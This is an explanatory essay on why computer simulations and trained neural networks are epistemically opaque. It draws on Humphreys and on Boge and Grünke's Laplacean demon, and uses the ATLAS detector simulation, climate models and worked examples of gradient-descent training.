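# Why learned models are opaque: complexity, the learning method, and what tracing the training process can show

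## What it means for a computation to be opaque

In the philosophy of science, a process is epistemically opaque to someone who does not, or cannot, fully know how it works. Philosophers have applied the term mostly to computer simulations and machine learning models. A simulation calculates step by step how a system, such as the atmosphere or a galaxy, behaves according to a mathematical model of it. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets from examples. Scientists rely on both, and both have a reputation as black boxes. Boge and Grünke (2019), in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, argued that simulations are opaque because they are complex, while learned models are opaque both because they are complex and because a learning algorithm, not a person, sets their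 parameters.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), in its 2026 revision, reports that practitioners and philosophers now accept that simulations are opaque. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) attributes a high degree of opacity to machine learning models too. Both kinds of program are opaque even though people wrote their code and the code contains a rule for every step. An algorithm is a finite sequence of unambiguous steps, but *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* (Greif) rejects as naive the expectation that this makes computer models paradigms of transparency.

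### How a simulation is built

Researchers who simulate a system usually begin with equations for how fast its quantities change. For example, suppose a cup of tea cools at a per-minute rate of 0.1 times the gap between its temperature and the room's. Time is continuous in this equation, but a digital computer works in separate steps, so the researchers "discretise" the equation by replacing it with a rule that moves ahead one minute at a time.

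new temperature = old temperature − 0.1 × (old temperature − room temperature)

Tea at 80 °C in a room at 20 °C drops to 74 °C after one step and to 68.6 °C after two. The exact solution of the equation after one minute is about 74.3 °C, so the program only approximates the model. Shorter steps would reduce the error but require more computation. A weather simulation also works in steps, calculating pressure, wind and moisture at every point of a grid, where each point affects its neighbours.

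Hubig and Kaminski (2017), in *Outlines of a Pragmatic Theory of Truth and Error in Computer Simulation*, describe the whole sequence as a pipeline from a physical picture of the system to a mathematical model, a numerical scheme like the one-minute rule, code, a run of the code, images of the results and finally a forecast. Each stage represents the one before it and can differ from it. Researchers also return to earlier stages and change a parameter or the size of the grid cells until the simulation behaves acceptably for their purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even the programming language, the compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions) or the computer can affect the resulting numbers.

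### How a neural network is trained

The standard example of a learned model is the neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The results go to the next layer. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

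Boge and Grünke use a textbook example of a network that computes "exclusive or", so its output is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Two hidden units are enough. The first computes the sum of the inputs and the second computes the sum minus 1, with negative results set to zero. The output is the first minus twice the second. For the inputs 1 and 0, the hidden units give 1 and 0, so the output is 1. For 1 and 1, they give 2 and 1, so the output is 0. This network has nine parameters, and a person can choose them by hand. Choosing parameters by hand is not feasible for the networks in actual use, which, according to Buijsman and Durán, typically have millions of weights and in the largest cases trillions.

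Researchers use an algorithm to find a network's parameters. The weights start at random values because units that started out identical would keep receiving the same changes. The program then feeds in examples with known correct answers and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from those answers. One common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct answer. It is close to 0 when that probability is nearly 100%, about 0.7 when it is 50%, and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

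Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, is the usual method for bringing the loss down. It repeats one small update:

θ′ = θ − εg

Here θ stands for all the weights and biases together and θ′ for their values after the update. The step size ε, also called the learning rate, is a small positive number that the researchers usually choose in advance. The gradient g is a list with one entry for each parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone went up slightly. Subtracting the gradient therefore moves the parameters in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. With the logarithmic loss, the gradient is

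g = (1/m) ∇θ Σ −ln p(y⁽ⁱ⁾ | x⁽ⁱ⁾; θ)

where m is the number of examples in the batch, x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th input, y⁽ⁱ⁾ is its correct output, p is the probability that the network with parameters θ gives to that output, and ∇θ means "the derivatives with respect to every parameter". The method is stochastic because the program computes g from a small random batch of examples and not from the whole training set. Each update is cheap for that reason, and also somewhat noisy.

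A network with a single weight w is simple enough to write out one update in full. Its output is w times the input, and its loss is half the squared difference between the output and the target. With w = 0.5, an input of 2 and a target of 3, the output is 1 and the loss is 2. The gradient is (1 − 3) × 2 = −4. A step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, which gives an output of 1.8 and a loss of 0.72.

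In a network with several layers, an early weight affects the loss only through the layers after it. Backpropagation uses the chain rule to work back from the loss through the layers, reusing derivatives already computed, so that a single backward sweep yields the whole gradient. One pass through the training set is an epoch, and Boge and Grünke mention that training may take tens of thousands of epochs. The researchers choose the number of layers, the step size and the batch size, but they do not set the individual weights by hand. They check the result on examples outside the training set, because a network can fit its training data closely and still do badly on new inputs.

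### Humphreys's definitions

The cooling rule and the SGD update both determine exactly what the computer does next. Even the "random" batches normally come from a number generator that is itself an algorithm. Boge and Grünke call this property algorithmic transparency, a term they take from Lenhard's *Epistemologie der Iteration. Gedankenexperimente und Simulationsexperimente* (2011). A computation is algorithmically transparent if written rules determine every step and anyone with access to the code can inspect those rules. But someone who can read a rule may still not know what happens when a machine applies it a billion times, so whether a process is opaque depends partly on who is trying to understand it.

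Most of the later literature starts from a definition that makes opacity relative to a person, given in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008). Under this definition, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque to the person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of them.

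Ordinary opacity is common. Most people don't know how a printer binds books, for example, but they could learn in an afternoon. Humphreys thinks essential opacity is what is new about computational science. Most simulations involve computations so fast and so numerous that no person or group can in practice reproduce or examine them all. He dates the change to the 1940s, when scientists first automated the path from theory to application so thoroughly that parts of it became inaccessible to them. Greif takes the phrase "given the nature of" the person to refer to the limits of real people in real situations, not to what is logically possible.

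### Fundamental opacity

A process that is opaque to people under Humphreys's second definition might not be opaque to a better-equipped knower. Boge and Grünke therefore add a third level, fundamental opacity, which would remain for any knower. Their formulas for the three levels differ in what they quantify over. Below, p is the process, X the agent, t a time and i a piece of information about p. R means that i is epistemically relevant to X at t, K means that X knows i at t, and N(X, t) = n means that X has the nature n at t.

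| Opacity | Who lacks something relevant | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | this agent, now | ∃i (¬K(X, i, t) ∧ R(i, X, t)) |
| Essential | this agent, at all times | ∀t ∃i (N(X, t) = n → ¬K(X, i, t) ∧ R(i, X, t)) |
| Fundamental | any agent, at all times | ∀X ∀t ∃i (N(X, t) = n → ¬K(X, i, t) ∧ R(i, X, t)) |

Because "at every time" comes before "there is a piece of information" in the second row, the missing piece may change from one moment to the next. Suppose someone reads a vast program and forgets the beginning before she reaches the end. She may have known each line at some point, but the program is still essentially opaque to her if she can never hold all the relevant lines in mind at once.

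Humphreys wrote that knowing all the elements is impossible. In the second formula, Boge and Grünke replace this with the claim that it never happens, reasoning that whatever is impossible does not occur. But something that never occurs may still be possible. A person who could learn bookbinding but never does would satisfy their formula, even though nothing in her nature prevents her from learning it. This mistake does not matter for large computations, where the obstacle is real, but "never" is best read as "never, however hard the agent tries".

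They also allow that an agent's nature can change over time. A person who acquired a far larger memory would have a different nature, and a process that had been essentially opaque to her might stop being so. So they class ordinary and essential opacity together as contingent, because both depend on the limits of a particular knower. Clear cases of fundamental opacity are harder to find. Their candidate comes from Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum theory in which particles have exact velocities that no conceivable experiment could reveal.

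### The Laplacean demon

Boge and Grünke use a version of Laplace's demon to decide whether a computation's opacity is contingent or fundamental. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence vast enough to know both the past and the future. A more modest demon is enough for judging algorithms. It can find out a program's starting conditions, compute enormously faster than any human, and analyse in detail the errors that hardware and software introduce, but it has no supernatural access to anything. Laplace thought of his demon as an extrapolation of the human mind, and for Boge and Grünke this makes it a fair test of what a natural being could know.

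If rules fix every step of a computation, a being with enough speed and memory can carry out every step. The demon is such a being, so at least one conceivable knower could overcome the opacity, which is therefore contingent. This applies to the largest simulation and to the training of a network. Given the initial weights and the data in the order the program drew them, the demon could recompute every update.

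Opacity that is contingent in this sense may still be permanent for everyone who uses the program, since no scientist is about to gain the demon's abilities. Boge and Grünke are more hopeful. They conclude that if people differ from the demon only in degree, they can move some way towards it by dividing the work among specialists who explain their parts to one another, or by using tools they understand well enough. The comparison with the demon does not show how far they can get, which depends on the case.

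In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) objects to the focus on knowers and argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from agents' limitations. The objection has some merit, since the number of steps in a program is a fact about the program. But the demon test determines only whether any knower could get past the obstacle, not whether the obstacle comes from the knower or the program. The demon's success is enough to show that one could, provided that following every step supplies everything relevant.

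### What counts as relevant

All three definitions depend on which elements are epistemically relevant, but Humphreys says little about how to identify them. He remarks that this varies with the kind of process, and gives the example of a mathematical proof, in which one reader considers a step essential to the justification and another finds it too trivial to count.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, turns this gap into a dilemma. Listing the elements of a simulation requires first deciding how finely to divide it. If the elements are coarse, such as the state of the system at each of a few dates, they are plainly relevant, but there are so few that a scientist can know them all from the output, and the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions and multiplications, no one can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. If most are not, the simulation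 again does not count as opaque under the definition. Letting relevance depend on each person's interests does not help either, since a process would then become transparent to anyone who stopped caring about it.

Boge and Grünke propose that, for someone interested in the output of a process, a piece of information is relevant if it helps to justify accepting that output for its intended purpose, or if it gives insight into how the process leads from input to output. Relevance still depends on a person's interests, but only to a limited extent, because someone who wants to use the output does not get to decide what bears on its justification.

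The criterion also shows why the number of steps is a poor measure of opacity. Someone who wants to trust the tea simulation can compare it with the exact solution, see that it is off by about 0.3 °C after the first minute, and judge whether that is good enough. Someone who wants insight can see from the rule that the tea cools quickly at first, then ever more slowly, and levels off at room temperature. Neither needs the list of subtractions. For a trained network, a good score on fresh examples helps to justify relying on its outputs for similar cases, but it reveals almost nothing about how training arrived at these weights. The same network may therefore be fairly transparent to a user who only needs to justify relying on it, but deeply opaque to a researcher who wants to understand how training produced it.

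The demon may also lack insight into a computation, even if it knows every step. Beisbart imagines a "super-scientist Susan" who knows every computation in a simulation and has checked each one. She may still not grasp which earlier values were the reason for a later one, or what would have happened if one step had gone differently. Boge and Grünke concede in a footnote that executing an algorithm does not by itself bring insight, though they expect the demon's complete view of the steps to be an excellent basis for it. The demon is better placed than Susan because it is fast enough to change any value, run the whole computation again and look at the result. But if insight means being able to tell what a process will do without going through it, an agent that has to rerun the process for every new question lacks insight. On that stricter standard, algorithmic transparency guarantees that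 the demon can know every step, but not that it understands the process.

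## Opacity from complexity in computer simulations

A simulation can be opaque simply because it has too many interacting parts or steps for anyone to survey. Boge and Grünke call this opacity induced by complexity. Their main example is the software that simulates ATLAS, a detector at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where bunches of protons cross every 25 nanoseconds. Physicists use the simulation to design equipment and to make estimates, such as how many events of a certain kind they should see if no new particle exists.

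### From a collision to a detector signal

A program called an event generator first calculates which particles come out of a collision. It starts with the hard process, the most energetic collision between two partons, which are the quarks and gluons inside the protons. Quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force between quarks, largely determines this calculation, which is a series of successive corrections. But even here, physicists assume they can split the calculation into a part that the theory supplies and a remainder that describes the partons inside the proton. Theorists have proved this split valid only for a small range of collisions. Physicists also have to choose the scale at which to make the split, an arbitrary choice that matters less as they include more terms of the series.

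The partons then radiate further partons, which radiate in turn, producing a parton shower. The program can order these emissions by the angle between partons or by their momentum at right angles to the beam, and the two standard generators, Pythia and Herwig, have traditionally made different choices. Physicists must stop the shower at some point, because certain quantities would otherwise grow without limit. According to Aad, Abbott and colleagues (2010), in *The ATLAS Simulation Infrastructure*, the shower calculation is most accurate for radiation at small angles and least accurate when there are many widely separated emissions of similar energy.

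The partons then combine into composite particles such as protons and pions, a step called hadronization. The energies are now too low for the method used in the hard process, so physicists use models that they designed to reproduce observations rather than derived from the basic theory. These models have many free parameters, and physicists fitted Pythia's to data from several kinds of collider. Many of the new particles then decay. The generator itself simulates the decay of any particle whose lifetime is shorter than the time light takes to travel 10 mm, and it ignores any effect the particle might have on the detector before decaying. A generator may also add an "underlying event", a further collision between other partons of the same two protons.

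The remaining particles go to Geant4, a program that moves each one through a geometrical model of the detector and records where and when it deposits energy. This stage draws on atomic, nuclear, solid-state and particle physics. Some of its models come from theory, but others are functions whose free parameters physicists fitted to measurements, partly because they do not know the exact composition and purity of the detector's materials. Digitization, the last step, adds noise and converts the deposited energy into the voltages and currents that the real detector would produce. The same analysis software can then process simulated and real collisions.

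Suppose the simulated events contain more low-energy particles than the real ones. The cause might be the shower cutoff, a hadronization parameter or the wrong amount of material in the detector model, and an error in one of these can hide an error in another. Boge and Grünke attribute the opacity mainly to this interplay. There are so many models, versions and parameter values that a physicist can hardly predict what a given combination will do.

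### The size of the program

Boge and Grünke estimate that about a million lines of code, in several programming languages, can be relevant to a full simulation. Aad and colleagues counted 250,000 lines in the simulation project itself and another two million in the ATLAS projects it depends on, excluding external packages.

The compiled code may be a hundred times as long. This factor is an extrapolation from a remark in Saam's *Understanding social science simulations* (2017) that a program with tens of thousands of lines may become several million lines when compiled. A person reading one line per second for eight hours a day could read a million lines in about five weeks, but would need more than nine years to read a hundred million.

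Many people wrote the code, so a physicist puzzled by it has no single author to ask. Boge and Grünke add that the documentation is usually sloppy.

### Documentation and testing

Boge and Grünke nevertheless think that physicists at ATLAS have overcome much of this opacity. The 250,000 lines of simulation code come with about 70,000 lines of commentary, as well as manuals and wikis. With this much commentary, someone who wants to know what a piece of code is for can usually look it up, although the amount doesn't show how good the commentary is. They therefore consider learning how a part works to be largely a matter of personal effort.

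The parts also correspond to physics models that people understood before they wrote the program. For example, the hard process and the shower can both produce the same final set of particles, which the simulation would then count twice. Physicists noticed this overlap by studying the two models, without having to search through machine code. They corrected for it by randomly rejecting some of the events in the overlap, so that each configuration counts only once.

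Developers test the parts separately and together. Boge and Grünke describe three testing systems, including one that checks each night's new version of the software and another that ran daily on a group of computers at University College London. Because the simulation is divided into stages, physicists can also test changes to one stage. Aad and colleagues explain that the generator's output can be stored, so physicists can run the same collisions through two versions of the detector simulation and compare the results. To check the detector models against real measurements, physicists fired particles of known type and energy at single components in test-beam experiments. For example, they fired electrons of 10 to 245 GeV at part of the calorimeter, which measures particle energies. They then adjusted the simulation of that component to fit the results and applied the adjustments to the simulation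 of the full detector.

The software keeps a history of each simulated collision, called the "truth", which links a signal in the detector to the particles that caused it. Real data have no such history. Aad and colleagues warn against reading the simulated history too literally. It has the form of a family tree, in which every particle has definite parents, but the generators model quantum processes. An electron and a positron, for example, may come from a Z boson, from a photon or from interference between the two possibilities, and in the case of interference the pair has no unique parent. A complete record of a simulation can therefore still misrepresent the physics.

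### Why this gives insight as well as justification

Good agreement with known data would justify some trust in the simulation even if nobody understood its parts. Johannes Lenhard argued in 2006 that scientists often have to settle for this, judging a simulation by its overall behaviour and learning to control phenomena with it while giving up insight into how it works. Boge and Grünke reply that physicists at ATLAS also judge the components and the relations between them. Humphreys described traditional transparency as the ability to break a process into steps that are acceptable both individually and in combination. Boge and Grünke think that ATLAS physicists achieve a fair amount of this transparency.

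Testing helps provide insight here because people already understand the purpose of each part. If the tests indicate that the code implements a physics model correctly, a physicist can reason about the model rather than the code. For example, someone who knows that the shower calculation works best at small angles can predict, without running the simulation, that it will be less reliable for events with many widely separated jets (sprays of particles) of similar energy. This counts as insight even by the strict standard that people must be able to work out what a process will do without going through it.

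How much insight physicists get depends on the stage of the simulation. For the hard process, a physicist can explain most of the calculation from theory. For hadronization, she may know what a parameter does in the model and that its value fits the data, but not why that value is the right one. She cannot learn why by testing the code. Boge and Grünke acknowledge that some sources of error remain opaque, but they think the ATLAS simulation counts as highly opaque only if a great many irrelevant details are treated as relevant.

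### Social, technological and mathematical sources

The remedy relies on dividing the work among specialists and on using further software to check the software. Kaminski, Resch and Küster (2018), in *Mathematische Opazität*, give reasons to doubt that this removes opacity. They distinguish three sources of it:

- The social source is that scientists build on the work of others, for instance on program libraries that they did not write and do not understand in detail.
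- The technological source is that they rarely know much about their equipment, which for a simulation means the computer.
- The mathematical source is partly the difficulty of the mathematical problem itself and partly the difficulty of following the code that solves it.

ATLAS has all of these. Outside groups write and maintain most of its event generators. Aad and colleagues report that a job is exactly reproducible only on the same type of processor, because the random number generators behave differently on different types. A physicist who asks a specialist or uses a testing tool may therefore replace one thing they do not understand with another.

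Boge and Grünke agree that this can happen, but expect the remainder to become almost negligible if the people involved communicate well and have the right technical skills. They also argue that none of the sources of opacity is unique to simulations. Scientists who use no computers still rely on colleagues to calibrate instruments they do not fully understand themselves, and theoretical physicists have long used approximations and educated guesses to deal with intractable equations.

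Kaminski, Resch and Küster do see something special in the mathematical case, because a simulation can justify accepting a solution even though the path to it remains opaque. Boge and Grünke reply that Richard Feynman also had a justification he did not fully understand. He introduced his diagrams for calculating particle interactions without a rigorous derivation. Freeman Dyson later supplied one, but Feynman admitted privately that he had never thoroughly understood Dyson's proofs.

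The example makes it plausible that opaque justification is older than simulation, but it does not show that anyone can overcome the opacity. The cases also differ, since Dyson could follow his own proofs from beginning to end. The blog post *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes a similar arrangement in revolutionary France, where many human computers produced huge mathematical tables. Each needed to understand only her own step, while a leading mathematician could survey the whole process, which nobody at ATLAS can do. Boge and Grünke's more modest claim, that good collaboration gives each member a great deal of transparency, seems right for anyone who needs to know what the parts do and how they fit together.

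### Entanglement in climate models

Climate models are harder to understand, although they are not obviously larger. Yale Climate Connections' *Why imperfect climate models are more helpful than you think* (2025) puts them at more than a million lines of code, and *Multi model ensembles in climate science* (Jebeile and Crucifix, 2020) mentions several million. *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* (Lenhard and Winsberg, 2010) argues that the parts of such models are so entangled that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to gain "analytic understanding", the ability to tell how much each part contributes to the model's successes and failures.

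O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, sets out their reasons. The parts of a climate model interact continually during a run, so no part makes a finished contribution to the result that someone could inspect separately. Programmers also add "kludges", inelegant patches that improve the performance of the whole model as it stands at the time. Later parts depend on earlier ones, including the kludges, which makes the earlier parts hard to replace.

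Suppose a climate model's cloud component makes the simulated Earth 2 °C too cold, and its developers have unknowingly compensated by adjusting another component so that it adds 2 °C. The model then produces the right temperature. If the developers replace the cloud component with a perfect one, the model becomes 2 °C too warm, and the improvement looks like a mistake. Testing the model as a whole cannot show which component was at fault.

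Lenhard and Winsberg support their argument with the history of projects that compare climate models. One project, which began in 1989, was meant to trace differences in performance to particular components, but a review in the late 1990s still listed unexplained errors. O’Loughlin thinks the errors may have remained unexplained because of the comparisons themselves. Thirty-one modelling groups took part, their models differed in many ways at once, and the knowledge of how each model worked was spread across many teams. Failure under these conditions is little evidence about whether the developers of a single model can diagnose its errors.

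Scientists have traced the causes of some model errors. Researchers at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research ran a model nearly 300 times in different configurations to find out why new emissions data made its surface temperatures too high, and identified the cloud components as the main cause. O'Loughlin also describes work by Gleckler and colleagues (1995) on 15 models, some of which implied that ocean heat flowed the wrong way in parts of the southern hemisphere. Gleckler's team suspected that the models misrepresented how clouds affect radiation. When they corrected for this with observational data, the implied heat flow was in the right direction.

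A defender of Lenhard and Winsberg could answer that such work only shows how the clouds behave in combination with the rest of the model. That is true, and it would matter a great deal in the example of the two cancelling errors. But O'Loughlin points out that scientists also have observational and theoretical evidence about individual components, which can help them decide which part to correct. These cases are evidence that diagnosis is possible, though it may still be very difficult.

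### How far the ATLAS case generalizes

Boge and Grünke suggest two reasons in a footnote why high energy physics may do better than climate science. Physicists can run controlled experiments, while climate scientists mostly have to rely on field observations. Physicists also share a well-established theory, the Standard Model, whereas climate models start from rather diverse assumptions. The test beams illustrate the value of controlled experiments, since nobody can isolate one component of the climate and study it under chosen conditions in the same way.

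The order of the computation probably also affects how opaque a simulation is. At ATLAS, the generator can finish before the detector simulation starts, and the detector does not affect the original collision. In a climate model, by contrast, the atmosphere and the ocean keep changing each other.

But the parts of ATLAS's simulation are still entangled to some degree. The version of Pythia it used interleaves the additional collisions of the underlying event with the parton shower. Aad and colleagues report that ATLAS had to refit the underlying-event model to recover acceptable agreement with data from the Tevatron, an older collider. Parameters fitted in this way can compensate for faults elsewhere in the generator. *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2022) argues more generally that fitted parameters and kludges are to some extent inevitable in complex simulations and gradually make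 their parts less independent.

The ATLAS remedy should therefore work elsewhere to the extent that people understand the parts separately, can test them against independent evidence and can keep track of how they interact. A program's length does not determine how well it meets these conditions. Even within one climate model, people understand the equations for the movement of air, which come from classical physics, better than the simplified treatment of clouds.

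## Opacity from the learning method

A physicist puzzled by part of a simulation can usually look up what that part is for. This isn't possible for a trained network's weights, because nobody chose them individually for a purpose. Boge and Grünke argue that this creates a second kind of opacity, which they call opacity induced by the method.

Boge and Grünke's example also comes from particle physics. In 2014 Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson trained networks to distinguish collisions that produce a hypothetical heavy Higgs boson from ordinary collisions that leave the same final particles. Physicists normally do this using quantities they calculate from the measurements, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before reaching the detector. Networks with five hidden layers that received only the basic measurements did better than networks with one hidden layer that also received the calculated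 quantities. Boge and Grünke conclude that physicists who use such networks gain accuracy but lose some immediate insight into how the physical quantities are related.

### The argument

Boge and Grünke do not number their premises, but their argument has this structure:

1. A learning algorithm sets the parameters without a person guiding the individual steps.
2. Nobody can work out those steps from the final parameters.
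3. The steps are relevant to insight into how the network came to perform its task.
4. Learning therefore adds an opacity that is not due to complexity alone.

Boge and Grünke call this lack of guidance the network's "quasi-autonomy". The term means only that nobody intervenes during training, and doesn't imply that the program has aims of its own. In a simulation, by contrast, the scientist repeatedly intervenes to tune the program to its task. They think that when scientists give up this control, it becomes opaque how the network succeeded.

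They also say that nobody can simply check the records of the steps because no researcher directed them, but a program can log its own updates without a researcher directing it. The lack of direction does mean that no person had a separate reason for each step. A physicist who raises a parameter in a simulation usually expects a certain effect and can tell a colleague what it was. Every update in stochastic gradient descent has the same rationale, which is to reduce the loss on the current batch.

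Boge and Grünke concede that complexity also contributes to opacity. The networks in their example had five hidden layers of 300 units each. If every unit is connected to every unit in the next layer, there are 300⁵, or about 10¹², possible paths through the hidden layers. They think it hardly conceivable that a simple algorithm could let a person track the flow of information along all of them. Training is also long. The physicists used 2.6 million training examples, so with batches of 100, for instance, a single epoch would take 26,000 updates.

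However, the number of paths is not evidence for a second kind of opacity, because the network would have just as many if someone had chosen the same weights by hand. Any opacity that comes from the learning method has to come from how the weights arose.

### A network with one weight

A very small example makes it possible to examine the learning method without the complexity. Suppose a network has a single weight w and its output is always w. The loss is half the squared difference between w and the target y. With a step size of 0.5, the update is

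w′ = w + 0.5(y − w)

so each example moves the weight halfway towards its target.

| Starting weight | Targets, in order | Weight after each update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, then 0 | 0.5, then 0.25 |
| 0 | 0, then 1 | 0, then 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The order of the examples affects the final weight. Starting from 0, training on target 1 and then target 0 gives a final weight of 0.25, while the reverse order gives 0.5. The table also shows that the training history cannot be inferred from the final weight, since 0.25 may come from two updates starting at 0 or one update starting at 0.5.

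These two facts are independent. If a program set w to the average of all the targets, their order would make no difference, but nobody could recover the targets from the result. An average of 0.5 could come from 0 and 1 or from two targets of 0.5.

The final weight can sometimes identify the training history. Suppose someone knows that the weight started at 0, that every target was 0 or 1, and that there were three updates. The final weight is then half the last target plus a quarter of the middle one plus an eighth of the first. A final weight of 0.375 is a quarter plus an eighth, so the targets must have been 1, 1 and 0, in that order. This works only because the order of the targets affects the final weight.

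So whether anyone can work out the steps from the final parameters depends on what else they know. In practice they are unlikely to succeed even for this tiny network, because a computer stores numbers with limited precision and each update halves the contribution of all earlier targets. In the standard 64-bit format, the first target usually no longer affects the stored value after fifty or sixty updates. In a large network, the effect of each example also depends on the values of all the other parameters at the time. Boge and Grünke are therefore right that the final weights of a real network do not show how training reached them.

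This is also true outside machine learning. We cannot tell from the sum 4 whether someone added 1 and 3 or 2 and 2, or from the final value of a parameter in an event generator which values physicists tried before it. If learned models and simulations differ in this respect, the difference must come from the missing guidance together with the relevance of the steps.

### How autonomous is training?

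Simulations also contain parameters that a program may have set. Parts of the ATLAS detector simulation are functions that physicists fitted to measurements, and fitting often means letting a program search for the values with the smallest error. Someone who fits a straight line to data by computer does not guide the search either, but hardly anyone would call the line opaque. Its slope and intercept have a plain meaning. The least-squares line also depends only on the data, not on how the program found it.

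Unguided training steps therefore contribute to a model's opacity only when people have not given the parameters a meaning in advance, or when the result depends on the path training took. Both are normally true of large neural networks.

People also control more of the training than the word "autonomy" suggests. Boge and Grünke note that researchers usually still tune the hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the step size, that training does not adjust. In his 2022 doctoral thesis, *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science*, Grünke adds that they have to specify the architecture and the training data. To train a network to tell cats from dogs, for instance, they need pictures of many kinds of cats and dogs from many angles.

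Researchers can also influence every update through the loss. One common method, weight decay, adds a penalty λw² to the loss, where λ is a positive number they choose. The penalty's derivative is 2λw, so each update also pulls the weight towards zero. In the one-weight network, a target of 1 would normally move the weight from 0.5 to 0.75, but with λ = 0.1 the weight moves only to 0.7.

Some such preference is unavoidable. Boge and Grünke cite the "no free lunch" theorem, by which all classification algorithms have the same average error rate on new cases across every possible way the data could arise. An algorithm can do better than others on a particular task only if its built-in preferences suit that task.

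Even so, Boge and Grünke describe a learning algorithm as a method for extracting information from data "in a largely model-independent fashion". Andrews (2025) rejects this view in *The Immortal Science of ML*, arguing that no scientific use of machine learning is free of theory, broadly understood to include any knowledge or prior conception of the subject. Andrews's reason is that any inference from observed cases to new ones needs background assumptions. When scientists use machine learning successfully, they bring in these assumptions as they formulate the problem, collect the data, and design, train and evaluate the model. Andrews criticises Boge for holding, in later work, that a simulation begins with a conception of its target while deep learning begins only with a conception of the data.

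The Higgs example supports Andrews. The training data came from a simulation, so theory shaped every collision in them. The physicists fixed the masses of the two hypothetical particles at 325 and 425 GeV. They also included only certain events, such as those with exactly one electron or muon and at least four jets. These choices required considerable knowledge of particle physics.

But physicists can make all these choices on theoretical grounds and still let the algorithm set every weight. Andrews's argument therefore doesn't refute the premise that nobody guides the steps. It does show that training is only partly opaque, because people who know why they chose the data, the architecture and the loss already understand some of the process. They still lack an account of how those choices led to these particular weights.

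### Who needs the history?

Boge and Grünke tie relevance to justifying or understanding the output of a particular process, so whether the training steps are relevant depends on which process someone is asking about.

Suppose a physicist wants to know why a trained network classified a collision as a sign of new physics. The network computes its answer from the collision data and its current weights. Two copies of the one-weight network that have both reached a weight of 0.25 will behave identically from then on, even though one started at 0 and the other at 0.5. The training history may suggest a useful way to interpret the weights, but the calculation doesn't use it.

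Grünke takes a different view in a chapter on chess programs, where he argues that the training steps are relevant to how a program plays because they determine the final parameters. The steps do determine the parameters, but someone who has the parameters can work out the next move without knowing the steps. He also counts every part of a process as relevant, arguing that too little is known about the program to rule anything out. This standard is much broader than the one in his paper with Boge.

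The steps are clearly relevant if the process to be explained is training itself, which starts with the initial weights and the data and produces the final weights through a series of updates. A researcher may want to know why two runs on the same data produced different networks, or whether a few faulty examples caused a particular error. In the one-weight network, explaining why the result was 0.25 and not 0.5 requires knowing the order of the targets.

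Boge and Grünke mention that some networks fail when their inputs change in small but specific ways. Researchers can test how often this happens in a given task, but they may struggle to find out why if the opacity comes from the unguided training.

Boge and Grünke point out that good test results do not fill this gap. Tests give insight into the ATLAS simulation because physicists already understand the models behind its code, but no earlier model of a network's weights existed for tests to confirm.

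Even a researcher who studies training rarely needs every step. They can tell from the one-weight network's update rule alone that each target counts half as much as the one after it, so the latest examples dominate. Boge and Grünke look for a similar overview of larger networks, since their proposed remedy is to track how much information the layers carry during training. The premise that the steps are relevant is therefore most plausible in a weaker form, in which some facts about the steps matter to people who ask about training but most individual updates probably do not.

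This makes it harder to separate the learning method from complexity. Someone who has the starting weight and the targets can replay the one-weight example in seconds, after which nothing about it is opaque. For a large network with the same information available, the obvious remaining obstacle is the sheer number of updates and parameters. Buijsman and Durán note that the weights adjust automatically, but they say people cannot monitor the process directly because there are so many weights.

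Boge and Grünke reply that a list of updates, however short, does not explain how the network came to succeed. That seems correct, but it is also true of a list of the steps in a simulation. Their best evidence that learned networks differ from simulations is that people studying a simulation can usually fall back on a model they already understood, while people studying learned weights cannot. Philosophers still dispute whether this amounts to a separate source of opacity.

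### Why this opacity is contingent

Boge and Grünke class method-induced opacity as contingent because their Laplacean demon could recompute the whole training run. To do this, the demon must know the inputs and the initial weights and biases. In the one-weight example, a demon that knew only the update rule and the final weight of 0.25 could not tell which history had produced that weight, however fast it calculated. It would need more information, which some knower could have had.

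They also deny that this opacity is new to science. Particle physicists use trained networks as instruments, and physicists often use instruments without knowing exactly how they work. In 2014 the ATLAS collaboration installed a new innermost layer of pixel sensors, the Insertable B-Layer, in its detector. Physicists did not know the layer's exact composition, which they needed to reconstruct particles' tracks correctly because particles can interact with its material on their way out.

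Physicists learned more about the layer by using the detector to examine its own material. Some photons turn into pairs of charged particles inside the material, and some hadrons (particles made of quarks) collide with its nuclei. Physicists located these events in data from 2015 and compared them with simulations. This gave them a kind of X-ray picture of the layer, detailed enough to show the capacitors on the sensor modules, and reduced the uncertainty about how efficiently the detector reconstructs charged particles. Boge and Grünke expect that a better understanding of neural networks would help physicists in the same way, by letting them estimate a network's errors and the range of tasks it suits.

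Boge (2026) returns to this comparison in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*. He still thinks delegating learning to a machine adds opacity, but points out that methods could be opaque long before machine learning. Even manufacturers only partly know how their instruments work in detail, and much of what they know comes from measurement or practical experience. Combining even a few components from different makers adds more uncertainty. Similarly, researchers often adopt a machine learning algorithm after it has done well on benchmarks, without knowing why it works.

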